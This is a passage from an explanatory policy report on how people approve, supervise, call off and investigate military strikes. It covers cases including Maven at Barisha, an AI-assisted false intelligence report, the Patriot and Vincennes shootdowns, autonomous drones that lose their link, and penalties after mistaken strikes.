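The approver was also under pressure, because if the car had contained a bomb, waiting could have led to dozens of deaths like those in the recent airport attack. But the strike took place in a residential courtyard, where it was clearly worth taking a few more seconds to look for children. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended steps that included giving one team member the job of questioning the others' conclusions.

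A second approver would be more useful doing that job than signing the same summary. Software might also be able to do it, if a commander asked for the best innocent explanation of what the camera showed. An answer such as "a man giving colleagues a lift" would prove nothing, but it might prompt someone to check.

### The vehicle at Barisha, 2019

The third strike took place during the US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes Maven's role, which the journalist Katrina Manson first revealed in her 2026 book *Project Maven*.

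Most US surveillance focused on Baghdadi's compound. About 300 meters away, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it.

One of the men inside, a 35-year-old called Barakat, told NPR that two friends were driving him home from their work at an olive press. They had bought coffee and were eating pumpkin seeds. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

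The military treated the vehicle as a threat to its forces and rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the result.

As far as the public record shows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Even a perfect vehicle detector would have led to the same decision, because the commander needed to know who was inside and where they were going. Only the men in the vehicle are known to have had that information, and the commander had little time to get it.

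Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than the evidence supports. The software drew attention to the vehicle, and a person decided what to do about it. Drawing attention to it still mattered, because the men would probably have got home if nobody had noticed the vehicle. The same detection might have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters. A detector gives a commander more objects to make decisions about, and many of them will appear when the commander is busiest.

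The wording of an alert is therefore important. An alert that reads "Vehicle, 300 meters, moving south" leaves the judgment to the commander, whereas "Possible threat" already includes part of that judgment.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An approver can also receive a conclusion with no image attached. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false. An analyst had used AI in preparing it and had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relayed CNN's account from four anonymous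 sources.

*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an operation to board a ship in which aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered an error. One source thought the incident had "almost started a war". The officer who would have approved the boarding was in much the same position as one approving a strike.

Keating treats the incident as a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the public accounts omit what the analyst asked the AI to do and how anyone found the mistake. The analyst might have accepted an invented answer or misread a correct one.

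Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. An approver who reads a fluent, well-organized report can't tell whether an analyst spent a week on it or pasted it from a chatbot. One remedy would be to mark the AI-generated claims in every report and link each to its evidence, so that an officer about to confront a nuclear power could open the shipping record.

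Someone stopped the operation in time, and how that happened is worth studying as carefully as the failure. It was mostly luck if an individual happened to notice the error, but if a planned check caught it, the military should use that check more widely.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Single incidents can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes.

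| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

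The change in the share of harmful strikes is also less certain than it looks. Roughly nine of 64 strikes were harmful, compared with a little over 30 of 153. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

In 2017 President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosening a rule that had required near certainty about avoiding civilian harm. That alone could explain the increase in both strikes and deaths per strike. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, so results from there may not apply elsewhere.

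Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. The title of The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events but can lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise.

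The figures count against the claim that AI made these strikes safer, because an improvement large enough to outweigh the looser rules would have lowered the rate. They don't rule out a smaller improvement. Maven may also have contributed to the extra strikes, since software that finds more targets may be one reason a force attacks more often.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by recording which strikes used AI and publishing the totals. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. If the department doesn't know whether software recommended a target, it can't judge how far the approver relied on the recommendation.

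### What witnesses told Congress, and the reply

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026. The commission can publicize problems but can't pass legislation. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reported that these witnesses doubted that human approval is enough.

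Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states agree on rules. A moratorium would prevent some errors, including any caused by officers trusting a machine's recommendation. It would not have prevented the Kunduz or Kabul strikes, where people misidentified the target themselves. A strict version could rule out software that finds mistakes, if commanders used its results to decide which targets to drop.

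Supporters of military AI reply that it can help the people who approve strikes. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarizes their case that AI may give commanders a better picture of the situation, reduce their mental burden and let them respond faster. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the chain and AI that controls it. He thinks the standard should be whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

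The problem with Deptula's distinction is that the same software can fit both descriptions. An officer who reads the evidence behind a recommendation uses the software as support. If another officer approves every recommendation within seconds, the software is close to being in control.

Whether AI gives reviewers more time depends on what commanders do with the hours it saves. A hypothetical team of ten people, each working 12 hours, can handle 100 targets if preparing each target by hand takes an hour and reviewing it takes 12 minutes. Software then cuts preparation to five minutes per target.

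| Choice | Targets | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 12 minutes |
| Keep the number of targets the same | 100 | 67 minutes |
| Keep the review time the same | 423 | 12 minutes |
| Aim for 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 2.2 minutes |

The supporters are right about the second row, and the witnesses are right about the last row. Wartime pressure is mostly toward the last row, because a commander can report how many targets were struck but not how many mistakes were avoided. A commander could resist this pressure by setting a minimum review time before the campaign and striking only as many targets as that time allows.

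Care and military success may conflict less than this suggests, because a strike that hits the wrong building also misses the intended target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The study also found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. Better planning might explain both trends, so the second finding doesn't prove that longer reviews make missions more successful.

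A headquarters could test its own approvers rather than rely on other people's experiments. Airport security services insert fictional images of weapons into the x-rays that screeners examine and record how many they notice. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises by slipping known mistakes into the recommendations at a realistic pace, such as a school still labelled as a military site, a car whose driver has an innocent reason for each stop, or coordinates that match the no-strike list. The officers' approval is a real safeguard if they catch 95 out of 100 mistakes, but if they catch only ten, the commander should find out why before relying on them in a war.

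## Supervising automatic fire and calling off an attack

The fifth approval point comes after someone orders a strike or switches on a weapon that fires by itself, when people may still be able to stop the attack. Unlike at the earlier points, the attack goes ahead if nobody does anything.

### Approval and veto

The US Army's Patriot air defense system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

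Suppose an operator always judges correctly but is so busy that she responds to only seven in ten of the objects that the software classifies as enemy missiles. If the system needs her approval to fire, three in ten real missiles get through, but she never shoots down a friendly aircraft. If she has only a veto, the battery fires at every real missile, but also at three in ten of the friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles. A force expecting a mass missile attack might reasonably accept that risk, but one with thousands of its own aircraft overhead should be much more reluctant.

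To use a veto, an operator needs a warning that the weapon is about to fire, a reliable picture of the target, a control that stops the weapon, and enough time to use them. If a launcher will fire in 40 seconds, and the operator takes 10 to notice the alert, 20 to check the target and 15 to stop the launch, the veto comes five seconds too late.

People are also bad at supervising automatic fire. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

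### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They stopped eight and probably the ninth, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

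The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

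Hawley attributes the Tornado's loss to automatic operation, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. It calls the battery "autonomous" because the battery had little contact with its headquarters. The crew may therefore have approved the shot. If so, an approval requirement alone wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew had no independent evidence and had learned to trust the computer.

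After this accident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so standby was the only thing preventing automatic fire. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant for them to prepare, but the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

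The tactical director thought he could still decide whether to fire, but he had already made that decision. Either he didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot under pressure. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have helped, because the false track looked like one.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defense units didn't share a common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 41,000 allied flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

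As with software that scores a whole population, Patriot errors were rare among all flights but common among the system's engagements. Patriots shot down one allied aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against allies.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required the batteries to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it. Iraq fired no more of them, so no one learned whether waiting for permission would have let any through.

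### What the crew of the USS Vincennes believed

In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time of the takeoff. A person decided to fire, but the case shows that an operator can have correct information available and still misread the situation and act on that mistake.

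The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's reports with the ship's data tapes:

| | What Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude just before firing | More than 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
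| Identification signal | Only the code that the airport had assigned to the airliner | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The F-14 identification probably came from a setting on the identification equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area the equipment was checking for signals didn't move with the plane. It stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, long enough to pick up a military aircraft on the ground. A crew member then labeled the airliner "F-14" on one of the large screens. Aegis did not make that identification and could not identify aircraft types.

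The altitude error is harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The sailor calling out updates was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The investigators also thought he might have read out the distance instead of the altitude. People also misremembered some of what happened, because the airliner was actually at 7,800 feet, and falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

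The ship's display made the error harder to catch. The large screens that the captain and his main advisers used showed position, course and speed, but not live altitude. To see altitude, someone had to check a small readout on an individual console. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him, but he relied on the shouted reports, according to the Central Command review that the Department of Defense published with the findings.

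Two or three minutes before the captain fired, an officer told him that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain of the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged that the plane was no threat to his own ship.

The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed about the importance of altitude, since a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked. That was a reasonable objection, but the reported descent was one of the captain's reasons to fire. A correct altitude would at least have made the officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be an airliner more plausible.

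The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, while his ship was turning sharply at 30 knots with one of its guns jammed. The first missile hit 38 seconds after he turned the firing key. Someone could have checked the altitude readout in that time, but everyone responsible for doing so believed they already knew what it showed.

### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Its wording doesn't make launch the cutoff, so the duty is sensibly read as lasting as long as someone can still stop or divert the weapon. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and controllers can redirect some cruise missiles, but no one can stop or divert an unguided bomb after release.

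Suppose the colonel in the bakery example had used a cruise missile with a flight time of eight minutes. Three minutes after launch, the major opens the recent image and sees the bread racks. If she needs two minutes to reach the colonel and he needs one to have the missile diverted, they save the bakers with two minutes to spare. If she has no direct line to him and her warning takes six minutes to arrive, the missile hits the bakery first. A force that buys missiles it can redirect should also make sure that a warning can reach the person who controls them.

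The duty to call off an attack applies once a mistake "becomes apparent", so a crew that stops looking after launch may never learn anything that obliges it to act. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target should prevent this, but what is feasible changes during an attack. A drone crew watching live video can keep checking until impact, whereas a ship's crew firing at a building hundreds of miles away may be unable to see it.

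When a force hits the same site repeatedly, each launch is a separate decision, and someone should first check what the previous impact revealed. The gunship at Kunduz fired for so long that hospital staff had time to telephone a US officer during the attack. At Minab, a damage check could have helped if the crew launched some of the missiles after the first one hit. If all of them were already in the air, only diverting them could have protected the pupils in the prayer room.

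Even an obvious mistake may not prompt an order to stop. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet after the engagement was first reported, the battle watch captain gave no order to break it off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The missiles fired by the *Vincennes*, which were from the same family, had reached their target in 21 seconds.

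The law on protecting civilians didn't cover these jets, but the practical problem was the same. The data link between ships and aircraft was down for about three hours that evening, the system for identifying friendly aircraft was unreliable, and the cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as a cause, meaning people didn't challenge a mistake firmly enough. The published accounts don't specify whether the cruiser was firing automatically.

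### When the operator loses contact

Many drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target, depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Once the link fails, the operator has no veto. What happens next depends on what the weapon can do and on what its users have allowed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026, describes several weapons:

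| Weapon | The operator's role | What it can do without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (earlier US versions) | Flies it and selects the target | Pursue the selected target |
| Quadcopters in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Selects the final group of targets | Adjust course, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate |
| Russia's V2U, reported in February 2025 | Launches it | Reportedly find, select and attack a target |

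Continuing an attack without a link is easiest to defend when the operator has already identified a military target that will still be there when the weapon arrives. The Ukrainian drones were attacking airfields, where targets are relatively easy to distinguish from civilian objects. An attack on a truck on a road is harder to defend, because a bus may pull up beside the truck after the operator loses the video feed.

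A force could make its weapons abandon the attack whenever they lose contact with the operator. That protects civilians, but it also lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. As a compromise, the weapon could continue only against a target the operator has already confirmed, within a small area and for a short time. If it can't meet all of these conditions, it should crash somewhere harmless or, if it can, return.

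In a harder example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it isn't clear whether the commander's original approval still covers what they attack, or whether the commander would be criminally responsible for an unlawful strike. Morally, the commander should at least have anticipated that the tanks might move, and decided beforehand whether the drones could search for them.

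Operators sometimes have more control than the technology requires. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack. A military could replace that approval with a veto by changing only its procedures.

### The operator or the person who chose automatic mode?

A supervising operator is responsible for a bad shot if she had a real chance to stop it and carelessly or deliberately didn't. She is also responsible if she switched to automatic fire against orders. If she had no usable veto, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the mode, wrote the settings, trained the crew and decided how much time the crew would have.

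The Tornado's loss fits this second description. The Patriot crew followed their rules and training, and US investigators concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew's superiors had chosen the broad criteria and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment.

The F/A-18 case is more disputed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The reprimand would be fair only if the evidence appeared on the director's screen in time for him to act. He should have known which mode his batteries were in, but whoever devised the standby arrangement had made an order to prepare equivalent to an order to fire. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed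 Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes the pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, as saying, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

The air-threat adviser on the *Vincennes* had a better chance to check than either Patriot crew, since the correct altitude was in front of him. The stress of battle and the lack of altitude on the main screens reduce his blame, but neither made checking impossible.

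*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, places more of the responsibility with designers and buyers. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military fields a system. The Patriot case partly supports this. The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and then used it in much busier airspace. But commanders could still have chosen semi-automatic mode, narrowed the criteria or trained crews to question the computer. In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

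Automatic fire is sometimes the right choice. A crew that had to approve every shot against dozens of incoming missiles might let some through and lose the people it was protecting. The commander who makes this choice should know how often the software mistakes friendly or civilian aircraft for missiles, how many such aircraft are nearby, and whether crews can stop a shot in the time available. If conditions change, for example because the missile attacks end or airliners start flying again, the commander has to decide again whether to leave automatic mode on.

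## Investigations and penalties after mistaken strikes

The sixth approval point, review after the strike, includes two decisions. A commander decides whether to attack again, and someone decides whether to investigate what went wrong. The second decision determines whether the people who approved the strike have to explain it.

### When a state must investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the most serious war crimes and put them on trial. Customary law requires states to investigate any war crime their own forces may have committed. The Just Security article *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, by two specialists in US military inquiries, describes a wider duty to investigate possible violations of the law of armed conflict in general.

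The difference matters after an honest mistake. The bakery strike was not a war crime, so a government that reads the duty narrowly could close the case once the colonel explained that he had believed the building was a drone workshop. Under the wider duty, it would also have to ask whether the staff did everything feasible to verify the target, and would soon find that nobody had opened the image.

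#### The fuel trucks at Kunduz

Human rights law can impose an additional duty, as a German case shows. On September 3, 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel trucks in northern Afghanistan. The trucks then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, a few miles from a German base. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared the fighters would use the trucks as bombs. Meanwhile, villagers came to collect the fuel.

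Klein had infrared video from two US jets, on which people appeared as dots, and an Afghan informant who insisted that they were all insurgents. His staff checked this at least seven times, always with the same informant. To get air support, the Germans had reported that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no troops were near the trucks. The pilots offered to fly low to scatter the crowd, but the Germans declined. Shortly before 2 a.m. the jets dropped two bombs.

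Nobody established the number of dead. Estimates go up to 142, and Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured. Federal prosecutors closed their case in April 2010 because Klein had been convinced that no civilians were there and so lacked the intent for a war crime. The armed forces found no disciplinary offense and later promoted him to general. The minister responsible at the time, a senior defense official and the chief of the armed forces lost their jobs over the handling of information about the civilian deaths.

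Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged 12 and 8 died in the bombing, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Court held that Germany's duty to investigate applied even though the deaths occurred in Afghanistan, partly because Germany alone could prosecute its soldiers there. But the judges unanimously found the investigation adequate, and they gave weight to the radio recordings and infrared images, which investigators had secured immediately and nobody could have altered.

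Hanan had complained about the investigation, so the Court did not decide whether the bombing itself was lawful. Its ruling doesn't bind the United States or Israel, but it suggests that a state needs a record of what an approver saw and heard at the time if it wants others to believe the approver made an honest mistake.

### How the United States investigates

The main US rule is Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). Just Security describes its stages. In an initial review, staff check whether US forces were operating at the reported place and time and whether the report duplicates another. If the report passes, they assess whether US operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians, and many cases end at that stage.

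Those assessing the bakery strike could correctly conclude that a US bomb killed eleven civilians and never ask why it happened. To find out why, a commander would normally order an administrative investigation, often called a 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it. The investigating officer interviews people, collects documents and recommends action. If signs of a crime emerge, the officer should refer the matter to criminal investigators immediately.

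Armed forces also carry out safety reviews, mostly after aircraft crashes and similar accidents.

| | Safety review | Command inquiry | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | Finding out what happened and recommending action | Finding out whether someone committed an offense |
| Who runs it | Safety specialists | An officer appointed by a commander | Military criminal investigators |
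| What witnesses risk | Little, since US forces can promise not to use statements for discipline | Discipline, or referral for prosecution | Trial and prison |
| Usual result | Changes to equipment, training or procedures | Findings, reprimands, removals from post | Charges, or a decision not to bring them |

The major from the bakery case might tell a safety specialist that the whole targeting staff skipped the image check because they had too many targets, but she would be unwise to tell a criminal investigator the same thing without a lawyer. A force that wants to find out what happened and keep the option of punishment needs a separate inquiry for each, and should secure the computer records before either begins.

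Command inquiries have a built-in weakness because the commander who orders one also sets its questions. An earlier study of more than 200 such Central Command investigations, cited by Just Security, found that the military rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site, and often relied on its own flawed or outdated records. An investigator who checks a mistaken target against the same faulty database the staff used can easily conclude that they acted reasonably.

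#### Is the instruction still in force?

The department's policy on civilian casualties formally remains in force. The Secretary of the Army proposed scrapping it in February 2025, but Hegseth had announced no decision as of April 2026, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). The Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a policy memorandum dated June 9, still lists it among its references. Federal law also requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to comply with it.

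The department has lost much of what it needs to carry out the policy. The Inspector General found that the Army had stopped funding a data platform that was due in October 2025 and would have standardized reports of civilian harm and stored them in one place. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The center that trained and advised commands was down to nine people by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Department of War (2026). The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. The Joint Staff replied that the department's components were still meeting their legal requirements, and the Under Secretary for Policy rejected the call for a compliance plan.

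The same under secretary, Elbridge Colby, had proposed in April to restart the wider program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, according to ProPublica (2026). He wrote that this would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the center was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant might help a small staff get through a backlog, but if it uses only military records, it could quickly repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

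### The World Central Kitchen convoy

The strike on aid workers in Gaza in 2024 led to unusually quick penalties. On the night of April 1, a convoy from the food charity World Central Kitchen delivered supplies to a warehouse after coordinating its movements with the Israeli army. The army said drone operators saw a gunman on one of the trucks. When three of the charity's cars left the warehouse, the operators thought one passenger was also armed, though he was probably carrying a bag.

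The officers running the strike believed that Hamas had taken over the cars. They didn't have the charity's agreed plan, and the operators couldn't make out its logo in the dark. A drone hit the three cars at 11:09, 11:11 and 11:13 p.m., killing all seven aid workers.

The army published a summary of its findings within four days. It dismissed the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, and the major who ran the brigade's fire support. It reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and the southern region. The army called the strike a grave mistake that broke its own procedures. Mark Binskin, a retired Australian air chief marshal whom his government appointed to review the case, also found serious failures to follow procedure.

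As in the Kunduz hospital attack, other people in the same force had the information that would have stopped the strike. No public finding identifies AI as a cause.

### Who pays for a mistake?

The table compares nine mistaken strikes. It covers penalties for individuals and leaves out compensation.

| Strike | Deaths | Where in the chain the blame fell | Who was penalized | Penalty | Report published? |
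|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Final decision, and the crew's reports behind it | Nobody | None | Yes, with redactions |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | Target development | Seven CIA staff, mostly mid-level | One dismissal, six reprimands | No, though the CIA director testified |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | 3 | Settings, training and supervision of automatic fire | A battalion tactical director | An Army board recommended a reprimand | In part |
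| Kunduz fuel trucks, 2009 | Up to 142 | Final decision | Nobody for the strike; three senior figures for the aftermath | Loss of office | NATO's no, the German parliament's yes |
| Hawija, 2015 | At least 70 | Damage estimate and coalition approval | Nobody known | None known | Years later |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | At least 42 | Final decision and headquarters checks | 16 personnel, including a general | Administrative measures, from counseling to removal from command | Yes, with redactions |
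| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Final decision | Nobody | None | Summary in 2021, redacted documents later |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Identification and final decision | Five officers, from major to regional commander | Two dismissals, three reprimands | Summary only |
| Minab, 2026 | About 156 | Target list and verification, by press accounts | Nobody publicly | None announced | No |

None of the nine strikes is known to have led to a criminal trial. In five, nobody is known to have been penalized for the strike itself. In the *Vincennes* case, a senior general recommended a letter of censure for the captain's air-threat adviser, but the Secretary of Defense rejected the recommendation.

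In these cases, therefore, junior analysts were not usually the scapegoats. The Belgrade strike comes closest, since the CIA dismissed a mid-level officer while the commanders who approved the target kept their posts. After the hospital and convoy strikes, people close to the final decision and some of their superiors were penalized, but more often the approver's career continued.

The penalties also bear little relation to the number of deaths. Seven people were reprimanded or lost their jobs after three deaths in Belgrade, while nobody was penalized after 290 deaths in the Gulf. One explanation is pressure from foreign governments. The victims in Belgrade were Chinese, and most of those in the convoy came from countries friendly to Israel, whereas the dead at Hawija and Kabul had no powerful government to act on their behalf. Another is that staff broke a clear procedure in the hospital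 and convoy cases, while at Hawija they could follow the estimation method correctly and still leave out the main danger. Nine famous cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

If penalties depend mainly on whether someone broke procedure, though, a military has a perverse incentive to keep its procedures vague, because investigators will rarely find that an officer checked an AI recommendation badly when no rule specifies how to check one.

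Less famous strikes seem to lead to even fewer penalties. In 2021 the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. None recorded any wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The lack of recorded discipline does suggest that further investigation was rare, but it is weak evidence that everyone behaved well or that nobody was penalized elsewhere, because the assessments are meant to establish whether civilians died.

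### Should honest mistakes go unpunished?

After the Kunduz hospital attack, the head of Central Command said it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike called it an honest mistake and found no criminal negligence. Both statements reflect a serious argument. Officers have to decide with incomplete information, and some decisions will be wrong however careful they are. If every error ends a career, officers will hide errors or wait too long to strike when a real car bomb is heading for an airport.

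But an honest officer can still be careless. The bakery colonel was sincere, yet he didn't ask the question that would have saved eleven people. US law already covers such failures, because dereliction of duty requires only negligence. Just Security adds that a serious inquiry shouldn't depend on whether civilians were targeted deliberately, since recklessness or gross negligence could also amount to a violation. An earlier analysis of Minab, quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), held that the failure "rises well above the threshold of an unremarkable mistake" even if it wasn't a war crime.

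A fair investigator would consider what the person knew and what a careful colleague would have done in the same position. An officer who made the required checks but was deceived by a good forgery deserves no penalty. One who skipped a quick check out of habit might deserve a reprimand, and so might the superior who tolerated the habit. If Cohen's sources are right that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, it would be hard to call that choice an honest mistake.

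The argument for leniency is that sparing people punishment brings out the truth, so that others can learn from it. Governments tend to forget that this argument doesn't justify punishing nobody while keeping the findings secret.

### What happened to the Minab inquiry

The Minab inquiry started quickly. Cohen's sources told him that within a week of the strike on February 28, 2026, the first two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. On March 11, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported a formal investigation that would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Two days later, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead it.

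That general submitted an initial version in April, according to members of Congress. On May 19, Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A draft Senate defense bill in June would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike*, 2026). On July 13, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the findings were not released in that time.

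#### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

Damage assessment has a third stage, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said this almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July. They also said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, letting only a few officers see it, even though it might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

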